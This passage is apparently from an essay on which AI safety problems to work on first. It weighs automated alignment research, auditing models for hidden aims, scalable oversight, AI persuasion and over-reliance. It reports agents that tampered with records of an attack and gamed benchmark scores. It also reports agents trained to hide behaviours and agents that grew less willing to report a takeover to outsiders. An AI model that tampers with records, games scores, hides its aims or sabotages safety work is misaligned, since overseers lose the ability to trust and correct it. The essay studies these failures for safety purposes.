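*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more direct test on alignment research. Agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it,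 and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. They shared their results and repeated this process for up to 48 hours. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

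The agents needed little guidance. They did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 that began from a human researcher's idea. They also explored narrowly. For example, 98% of the methods for reducing agreement with mistaken users relied on the same basic technique. This looks like the lack of variety that worries Trammell, although here how broadly the agents searched made no clear difference to the results.

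The methods reduced these problems but did not eliminate them. When Chen and colleagues reran the experiment on agreement with mistaken users, the full system closed 23–29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. In a separate test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The early version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training.

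This speed depended on short experiments. Five agents made about 150 attempts, or about 30 rounds each, in two days because each training run took only half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days. If each round took three days, 30 rounds would take three months, however many agents took part.

Agents have done much worse at research when they had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a certain kind of model meets data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two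 papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had not expected this. But the agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human authors later criticised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

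Both agents finished with more than half their AI budget unspent, so more copies or faster thinking would probably not have fixed the papers. They needed better judgement about when to give up an idea and when a result was good enough. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, though, and graders who had spent months on the same questions may have preferred their own approaches. Stronger models have come out since, but Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that take experienced people hours or days.

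The most striking successes have been in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Mathematicians have worked on versions of this question since the 1930s. Zarov and colleagues report that around 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that produced the final proof.

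On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which dates from 1950. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, The Next Web reported. Getting a proof accepted by mathematicians can take much longer than finding it. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving Navier–Stokes, but it won't consider awarding the prize until at least two years after a solution is published.

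If results like these hold up, the 100-year half-life of conjectures is probably out of date. If AI made a solution ten times as likely each year, the half-life would fall to ten years, and the chance of solving a typical open conjecture by the end of 2039 would rise from 9% to about 60%. But we can't tell how much the rate has changed from a list of successes without knowing how many problems the agents tried and failed to solve.

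In both mathematics and the work on alignment failures, agents could quickly check whether an attempt had worked. A computer can check a formal proof, and a benchmark can score a newly trained model in minutes. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a new concept of a machine's goals is right. These successes are therefore good evidence that AI can speed up research that has quick tests, but much weaker evidence that it can speed up the slow theoretical work that worries Soares.

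### When can people leave a problem to AI?

People can safely leave a problem to AI only if they don't need the solution before they can trust the AI's work, and if capable AI arrives early enough to solve the problem before the deadline.

If researchers ask an AI system to develop a method for detecting whether AI systems are secretly sabotaging their work, and that system is itself a saboteur, it could give them a method that misses its own sabotage. They would already need a working method to notice the flaw. A mathematician can accept a Lean proof from a system she distrusts because a separate program checks that it proves the formal statement. But the program doesn't check what the statement means, so if it is supposed to mean that an AI system is honest, someone still has to judge whether it does.

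In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests dealing with this in stages. He is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check by experiment or with formal methods. For example, researchers could train a model to sabotage experiments and test which supervision methods catch it. AI could do a huge amount of this checkable work, and people could use the results to make it safe to automate the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research. Carlsmith writes in the subtitle that "we have a real shot" but can fail in many ways.

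His approach makes the trust condition easier to meet, but it has a serial span of its own, because people have to finish enough of the checkable research before they hand over the rest.

Let C be the date when AI can do the remaining work and people have good reason to trust it. If the work would take people S years and AI does it a times as fast, deferral succeeds only if

C + S/a < D

where D is the deadline. Suppose trustworthy AI researchers arrive at the start of 2029 and the deadline is the start of 2033. A theory that would take people 12 years is then ready in time only if AI works more than three times as fast. If somebody starts at the beginning of 2027 and completes two years of the work before the handover, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Starting now can therefore help even if AI will do most of the work.

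*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that it often makes sense to leave work for later AI. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for drugs by hand today will make little difference. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave every problem to aligned superintelligence. For example, AI may be able to damage public reasoning before it can help repair it, and a small group could use AI to seize power before there are more capable systems that might have prevented it.

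Some solutions also take time for reasons that better AI wouldn't change much. Countries may need years to negotiate a treaty, and politicians usually serve fixed terms. Other opportunities disappear once people know who has won the race to superintelligence. Before then, two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits to a 20% chance of getting them all, so both would have reason to agree to share, but the winner would no longer have that reason afterwards.

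People can also work now to make deferral more likely to succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting data in important fields and preparing well-defined questions so that AI can help sooner. Getting that help even a few months earlier could matter if AI were advancing very quickly. Chen and colleagues' experiments depended on such preparation, because the agents used public benchmarks that other researchers had already built. Without an initial review of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though each figure comes from a single run.

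### What if nobody notices the mistakes?

Plans for automating alignment often involve a series of AI systems, each of which helps people align the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) describes three ways this could go wrong. A misaligned system could sabotage the research. People and AI could fail to find a solution, though they would at least know they had failed. Or research that looks convincing could contain a serious mistake that nobody notices, leading people to deploy a misaligned system they believe is safe.

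*Automated alignment is harder than you think* focuses on unnoticed mistakes because they could happen even if every AI researcher was trying to help. Much alignment research involves vague tasks without a clear test of success, and people find many of these hard to supervise. Adding more AI reviewers may not help if they all overlook the same thing. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a certain mistake. The chance that all ten miss it is about one in 170,000 if their errors are independent, but still 30% if they are copies with exactly the same blind spot.

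Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside, but recent incidents give some reason to worry about it. Chan and colleagues report that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of their agents' attempts, though most of it consisted of resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. They caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

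Training agents to cooperate may also make them harder to oversee. The model in *Avalon-M1* almost always refused to take harmful actions, before and after its training in groups. But in two of the three situations that tested oversight, one involving an AI takeover and the other a cyberattack, the agents became less likely during training to tell people outside the group what was happening. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the training did not reward such reports, but they did not test that explanation.

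These objections are strong against relying on deferral alone, but weaker against using it for research that would probably finish too late anyway. On Kokotajlo's distribution, a theory that takes 25 years to develop, if started in autumn 2026, has only a 10% chance of being ready in time without help from AI. Handing the work to later AI systems could easily improve on that, even if the result is uncertain, particularly if people had already begun the theory and knew enough to recognise bad work.

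### Safety research has to keep up with capabilities research

AI that speeds up safety research will probably also speed up the research that makes AI more capable, which brings the deadline closer. Suppose that, at today's pace, safety research needs another S years and capabilities research would produce dangerous AI in M years. If AI makes safety research a times as fast and capabilities research c times as fast, safety research finishes first only if S/a is less than M/c, or equivalently if

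a/c > S/M

For example, suppose AI begins to do most research at the start of 2029. At the old pace, safety research would need four more years and dangerous AI would be six years away. For safety research to finish first, the factor by which it speeds up must be more than two thirds of the factor for capabilities research.

| Capabilities research | Safety research | Dangerous AI arrives | Safety research finishes | Slack |
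|---|---|---|---|---|
| no faster | no faster | January 2035 | January 2033 | 2 years |
| 6 times as fast | 6 times as fast | January 2030 | September 2029 | 4 months |
| 6 times as fast | 3 times as fast | January 2030 | May 2030 | −4 months |
| 6 times as fast | 6 times as fast, except for one year that AI can't shorten | January 2030 | July 2030 | −6 months |

Even when both kinds of research speed up equally, the slack shrinks from two years to four months, leaving much less time to recover from a mistake or get people to adopt the solution. In the last row, no speedup of the other three years of safety research would be enough, because the one year that can't be sped up lasts until the deadline. That year might be a study of how AI affects people, where AI can speed up the analysis but not the year of observation.

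AI may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that developers can judge capabilities by fairly objective measures, such as revenue, but must rely on people's fallible judgment to assess alignment. Developers can also usually recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but perhaps not from a failed attempt to align it. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on it is harder to get.

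*Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* notes that many tasks in alignment research are ordinary software and machine-learning work, such as writing and debugging complex code. AI should speed these up about as much as it speeds up the same tasks in capabilities research. Companies also decide how much of their AI labour to devote to safety, and governments could influence that decision. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider supporting safety research with tax incentives, prizes and access to computing power. These measures would help most with research that can be divided among more copies of an AI system.

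Steps that must happen in sequence can slow capabilities research too. Suppose that in the example, developers need six more training runs to build dangerous AI, each taking three months and depending on the last. Dangerous AI then couldn't arrive before July 2030, however fast AI does the rest of the work. Safety research that was three times as fast as before would finish in May 2030, two months before that.

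## Which misalignment and epistemic problems are urgent by these tests?

Later AI systems may speed up some safety research much more than the rest, so work on two equally important problems can need to start at very different times. Six problems cover most of that range. Three concern misalignment: finding hidden aims in a trained model, supervising work that people can't check, and developing a theory of goals and agency. The other three concern judgement: persuasion and manipulation by AI, over-reliance on AI that weakens people's own judgement, and AI's competence at philosophical questions.

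A problem's urgency depends mostly on its serial span and its deadline. It also depends on how much work other people will do on the problem, whether later AI could take it over, and whether other solutions depend on it. On Kokotajlo's distribution, a year's delay lowers the chance of finishing in time by about nine percentage points for work due around 2031 and about three for work due around 2035. On Ord's broader distribution, the drop is about four points for either date.

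### How many people work on each problem?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same writer's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He assigned each technical organisation to one area, and adding up the active ones gives these totals:

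| Area | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations, which test what models can and will do | 100 |
| AI control, which tries to get safe work from models that may be misaligned | 11 |
| Agent foundations, the theory of goals and agency | 8 |

These figures are rough. The count puts all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability, although the company also has teams for other safety work. One commenter said that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that the writer had raised his figures for past years, and inferred that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low.

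Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) groups researchers by agenda and also finds them spread very unevenly. It estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' behaviour through training, and between one and ten on each of several theoretical agendas. Even if the true number of people working on agent foundations is four times the first count, they make up only about 5% of technical safety researchers.

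Neither count has a category for persuasion, over-reliance or philosophical competence. But psychologists, teachers and election researchers work on related questions without calling it AI safety, so counting only safety groups would make persuasion and over-reliance look more neglected than they are.

### Will other people solve a problem anyway?

We can't tell from a headcount who will work on a problem later. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, published in November 2025, Wei Dai suggests asking whether company leaders and government officials recognise the problem. He calls a problem legible if they understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI, or allow others to, while it looks unsolved. One legible problem is that models could help terrorists make biological weapons. A problem is illegible if leaders may overlook it because it is obscure, hard to understand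 or in a common blind spot.

Dai argues that if leaders are waiting to deploy AI until the problems they recognise are solved, solving one of them sooner also brings deployment closer. That leaves less time for the problems leaders don't recognise. Work on recognised problems may therefore have little value or do harm. Getting leaders to recognise another problem is almost as good as solving it, because they will then wait for that one too.

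The argument depends on leaders waiting, and several readers doubted that they would. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if somebody clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that his argument then applies only to problems likely to hold up deployment.

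The value of solving a recognised problem sooner depends heavily on whether leaders would delay deployment until it is solved. Suppose, as an invented example, that extra work would bring the solution forward by a year. If leaders won't wait, this adds ten percentage points to the chance that the solution is ready in time. If they will wait, deployment comes a year earlier, and researchers lose a ten-point chance of solving an equally important problem that leaders have overlooked. With a 20% chance that leaders wait, the extra work on average gains eight points and loses two, so it is clearly worth doing. With a 70% chance, it gains three and loses seven.

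OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026, but only for weeks, and after obvious incidents. This is some evidence that leaders will wait for solutions to problems that cause visible accidents, but it is no evidence that they will do so for other problems.

Readers also gave reasons to work on recognised problems even if leaders do wait. One reader agreed with Christiano that safety work is most valuable close to the danger, and added that by then most of the serious problems will be easy to recognise. The same reader thought that a lot of useful work wouldn't speed up deployment. For example, no company would delay a model because the document describing how it should behave was mediocre, so improving that document makes the model safer without bringing its release forward.

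In a footnote, Dai gives a reply based on Paul Christiano's views, that researchers may have to align current models before they can learn to align much stronger ones. A reader had the opposite worry, that progress on recognised problems often makes the unrecognised ones worse. His example was training on people's ratings, which can teach a model to look good to the raters.

Another reader said safety researchers already choose problems that companies would otherwise neglect, and disagree mainly about which problems will become obvious in time. This seems right, and whether a problem will become obvious in time separates the six fairly well. A model caught pursuing a hidden aim makes news, but a slow loss of judgement, or a philosophical mistake built into a plan, may never produce an incident.

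### Finding hidden aims in a trained model

A model may learn an aim during training that nobody intended, and not reveal it when asked. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI investigator could discover such aims. They trained copies of a language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing a model that behaves that way. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Every combination was used, which made 56 models.

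The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and 58% with the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue.

That average combines very different results for models trained in different ways. The best tool raised success to over 80% for models that had learned from documents. It helped much less for models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all after the stronger training against confessing. Tools that examine the network's internals did worse overall than the best conversational ones, and one meant to make the target more honest lowered success to 22.3%.

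Real audits could be harder than this one, because the investigator had ten guesses and knew there was something to find, and because a capable model that had developed its own aim might hide it better than a model trained to play a part. They could also be easier, because a stronger investigator would probably have found more.

Finding hidden aims in AI systems is very urgent, because people need to be able to do it before AI does most AI research. They can't safely leave the problem to AI, since a misaligned system could sabotage the search, and they need to solve it before they can trust any other research that AI does. By Soares's rule of thumb, this work divides well among many people because it relies heavily on observing models, and each round of experiments takes weeks or months. One more person would add only moderate value, because over 200 people already work on interpretability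 and evaluations. The value is probably higher for someone who works on the hardest targets, where current tools hardly help.

### Supervising work that people can't check

Developers train models partly by having people judge their answers. That stops working when nobody can tell whether an answer is good, as can happen with a long, unfamiliar argument. Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI in such cases.

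One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. If one system claims that a huge calculation gives a certain result, the other can point to the line it says is wrong, and the judge has to check only that line. In theory, a judge who could follow long enough debates could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would take far longer than anyone could wait.

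*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that AI's main advantage over people will probably be what it has learned about the world, not how much it can compute. A judge can check one line of arithmetic, but there may be no single step to check in a claim that a chemical will be toxic if the claim is based on patterns in millions of experiments.

The experimental results are modest too. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who tested oversight in four games, including debate and finding malicious code. They rated the AI systems on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about 91% of the points on average. They also tried chains of overseers, in which each system helps supervise a stronger one. When the final system was 400 points stronger than the original overseer, oversight worked less than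 52% of the time.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly finds that the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical. Scoring each step of a model's reasoning has worked better, but mostly in mathematics and programming, where somebody can check each step. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading company using scalable oversight methods like these on its products. Companies may be using some without saying so.

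This problem has the same early deadline as hidden aims, and people can't leave it to AI for the same reason. More of the other solutions depend on it, because people who want AI to develop a theory of agency or answer philosophical questions will need some way to judge the result. The steps that must be done in sequence will probably take a few years, because the work combines theory with experiments that take months.

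Companies will do some of this research anyway, because they want models that are good at such tasks. But a company can sell work that merely convinces its customers, so it has less reason to fund the last and hardest part. Oversight therefore seems very urgent, and one more researcher seems likely to help a lot. The second judgment is less certain, because nobody has a good count of the people already working on oversight.

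### A theory of goals and agency

Researchers in agent foundations ask what it means for a system to have a goal, and whether the system would keep that goal if it learned new concepts or rewrote itself. Developers could use good answers to decide what to look for in a model and to predict which training methods would still work on a much more capable one.

Arb Research's list of 2025 results includes a theorem by John Wentworth and David Lorell about translating between concepts. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about what they will observe, but use different concepts to do it. The theorem gives conditions under which one agent's concept must correspond to something in the other's thinking. Roughly, the concept has to explain what the observations have in common, and it must still be possible to work out the concept when some observations are missing. The temperature of a bath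 is a simple example, because it explains why several thermometers agree and anyone can estimate it from a few of them. If important human concepts meet these conditions, people might be able to find them inside an AI, though that is still a long way from knowing a trained model's goals.

The steps that must be done one after another could take ten years or more, though the evidence for any figure is weak. The deadline is later than for hidden aims if people can control AI with cruder methods until superintelligence is close. Later AI could take over the work, but only once people can judge theories they didn't develop themselves.

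If the span is about ten years, a year's delay loses a third as many points as it does for hidden aims under Kokotajlo's distribution, but just as many under Ord's. If the span is 25 years, a year's delay loses about one point or less under either distribution.

With so few people in this area, someone who brings a different idea can add a lot. If each of eight theorists had an independent 2% chance of finding the right framework, a ninth would add 1.7 percentage points to the chance that anyone found it, while the hundredth theorist would add less than 0.3. Someone who worked on the same idea as an existing theorist would add little.

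### Persuasion and manipulation by AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether AI can change people's minds better than skilled humans can. The experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten UK policy proposals. Each then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, either an AI or a person, without being told which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants rated the proposal again afterwards. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

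| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points in the first experiment to 4.1 in the second. No individual persuader beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

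The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to messages of human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. How much they suspected a partner of making things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

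In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from the first three experiments to rate the proposals again, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so friends, doctors or people speaking face to face might do better against AI. Nobody yet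 knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

AI can already persuade people, though the evidence that this causes lasting harm is weak. Studies of single conversations take months, but measuring the effects of two years of regular conversations would take at least two years. Other solutions depend on understanding AI persuasion, because a misaligned AI could use it on the people auditing it. The results suggest limiting auditors to short, slow messages from the system they are examining, which would reduce its advantage over a skilled human but not make it harmless.

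Governments and companies can easily recognise the danger, especially around elections, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded these experiments. AI can also help, since it can check claims much faster than people. Persuasion is therefore moderately urgent overall, and one more person working on it would be moderately valuable. Research on repeated conversations is more urgent than the rest, because nobody can shorten the time it takes.

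### Over-reliance that weakens judgement

People who hand a task to AI get less practice at doing it themselves. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The rate at which doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in unaided examinations fell from 28.4% before the AI arrived to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth. The study compared two three-month periods, so something else may have changed between them, and spotting growths on a screen is different from judging an argument. Still, the result is worrying for skilled professionals over such a short time.

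A five-year test of how AI advice affects people's judgement needs a measurement at the start, so researchers who want a result in 2032 must first test people in 2027. If they don't, AI can't recover the missing measurements later. People who don't use AI, who are needed as a comparison group, also become harder to find each year. Any remedy would take more time after the test, because schools, employers and professional bodies would have to change how people learn and work.

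Others will probably notice a loss of skill where they already measure performance, as hospitals do, but hardly anyone measures how well civil servants judge the advice they receive. Supervising AI depends on people who can judge its work, so losing that skill would weaken the methods researchers hope to use against misalignment.

The first measurements are therefore very urgent, and the remedies less so. One more person contributes a great deal by starting a long study that nobody else would have begun, but much less by adding another short one.

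### AI competence at philosophical questions

Some questions that matter for AI have no agreed test for a correct answer, such as what would count as evidence that a machine is conscious, or when it is right to override what somebody wants for their own good. Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about such questions, including noticing when an attractive argument is wrong.

Dai's list *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* gives two reasons why AI will need this ability: people plan to use AI for safety research, much of which is conceptual, and they could make catastrophic mistakes about philosophical questions after AGI. In November 2025 he described the problem as "largely still illegible and hence neglected", though this is his own assessment rather than a measurement. The closest experiment is probably one by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, in which agents showed poor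 judgement about which research ideas to pursue.

A reader of Dai's earlier post asked why people couldn't put off most philosophical problems until after AGI, as long as the AGI let them correct it. The reader conceded that public pressure could make people use that ability to replace right answers with wrong ones. Another reader thought that many of these problems matter only for extremely capable AI, so working on them now would achieve nothing and aligned superintelligence would have to solve them.

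These replies are good reasons to put off answering philosophical questions, but weaker reasons to put off making AI competent at philosophy. Before leaving a philosophical question to AI, people need a way to tell whether it reasons well about philosophy. They will need this early if they also leave conceptual alignment research to AI.

Nobody knows how long the steps that must be done in sequence would take. A basic test might take a year to build, while a theory of what makes philosophical reasoning good could take as long as philosophy has taken so far. The work on testing is therefore probably urgent. So few people are doing it that the first capable people to try could be very valuable, but there may be so few because nobody can see how to start.

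### Does misalignment have to come first?

A method for preventing a misaligned AI from taking control is useless once one has done so. Epistemic problems may have no such deadline. Suppose that each year, 3% of the people who can still do their jobs well without AI permanently lose that ability. After five years, 86% of the original group would still have it, and after ten years, 74%. A remedy would still be useful at either point, but with each year of delay, another two or three percent of the original group would permanently lose the ability.

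A gradual problem of this kind is easy to put off year after year, because a problem with a sharp deadline always looks more urgent. In the illustrative distribution from earlier, delaying work on a four-year problem with a sharp deadline by one year lowers the chance of solving it in time by ten percentage points. People may also fail to notice the harm from the gradual problem, because it takes good judgement to tell whether your own judgement has got worse.

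Epistemic failure can also make misalignment harder to deal with, even when it doesn't affect the AI itself. Suppose there is a 30% chance that researchers will find strong evidence that a new AI is dangerous. If they do, the chance that leaders and the public will act on it is 60% if they can weigh the evidence well and 40% if they can't. Poor judgement then raises the chance that researchers find such evidence and no one acts on it from 12% to 18%.

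The main argument for putting misalignment first is that it alone may be irreversible. People might be unable to recover from an AI takeover, whereas countries have recovered from decades of propaganda, and smoking rates eventually fell. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggests that opinions changed by a single conversation largely revert.

Readers of Dai's post disagreed about a related problem, gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over economic and political roles. One reader considered it separate from alignment because people could lose power to a small group that controls perfectly obedient AI. Another noted that opinion was sharply divided between people who found the danger obvious and people who thought solving alignment would remove it.

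The argument from reversibility is convincing when everything else is equal, and it justifies putting more total work into misalignment. It is a weaker reason to delay work on judgement. An epistemic failure could also be irreversible, because misled voters or officials could hand power to an AI or a small group that never gives it back. And most of the people who can run a five-year study of doctors or civil servants would not otherwise be searching for hidden aims.

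### The verdicts compared

| Problem | Serial span | Deadline | Urgency | Value of one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aims | months to a few years | before AI does most AI research | high | medium, higher on the hardest cases |
| Supervising work people can't check | probably a few years | before AI does most AI research | high | high |
| Theory of goals and agency | perhaps 10 to 25 years | before superintelligence, if cruder methods work until then | medium, or low if it takes 25 years | high with a new idea, otherwise low |
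| Persuasion and manipulation | months, or years for repeated conversations | already passing | medium, higher for long studies | medium |
| Over-reliance | at least five years | gradual | high for first measurements, medium for remedies | high for starting a long study, otherwise low |
| Philosophical competence | unknown | before people leave conceptual research to AI | probably high for tests | high if anyone finds a way to make progress |

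The verdicts on hidden aims have the best support, because researchers have measured how well current methods work and roughly how many people are working on them. The verdicts on supervision have slightly weaker support, because nobody has counted the people working on it. For persuasion, there is good evidence of what AI can do in one conversation but very little about how it affects people over years.

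The evidence for the verdicts on the other three problems is weak. The urgency of a theory of agency depends on how much serial time the work needs, which nobody has measured. The case on over-reliance rests largely on one observational study of a medical skill, and a long-term study that found no decline in judgement would weaken it a lot. For philosophical competence, there is no test that could show whether AI is getting better.
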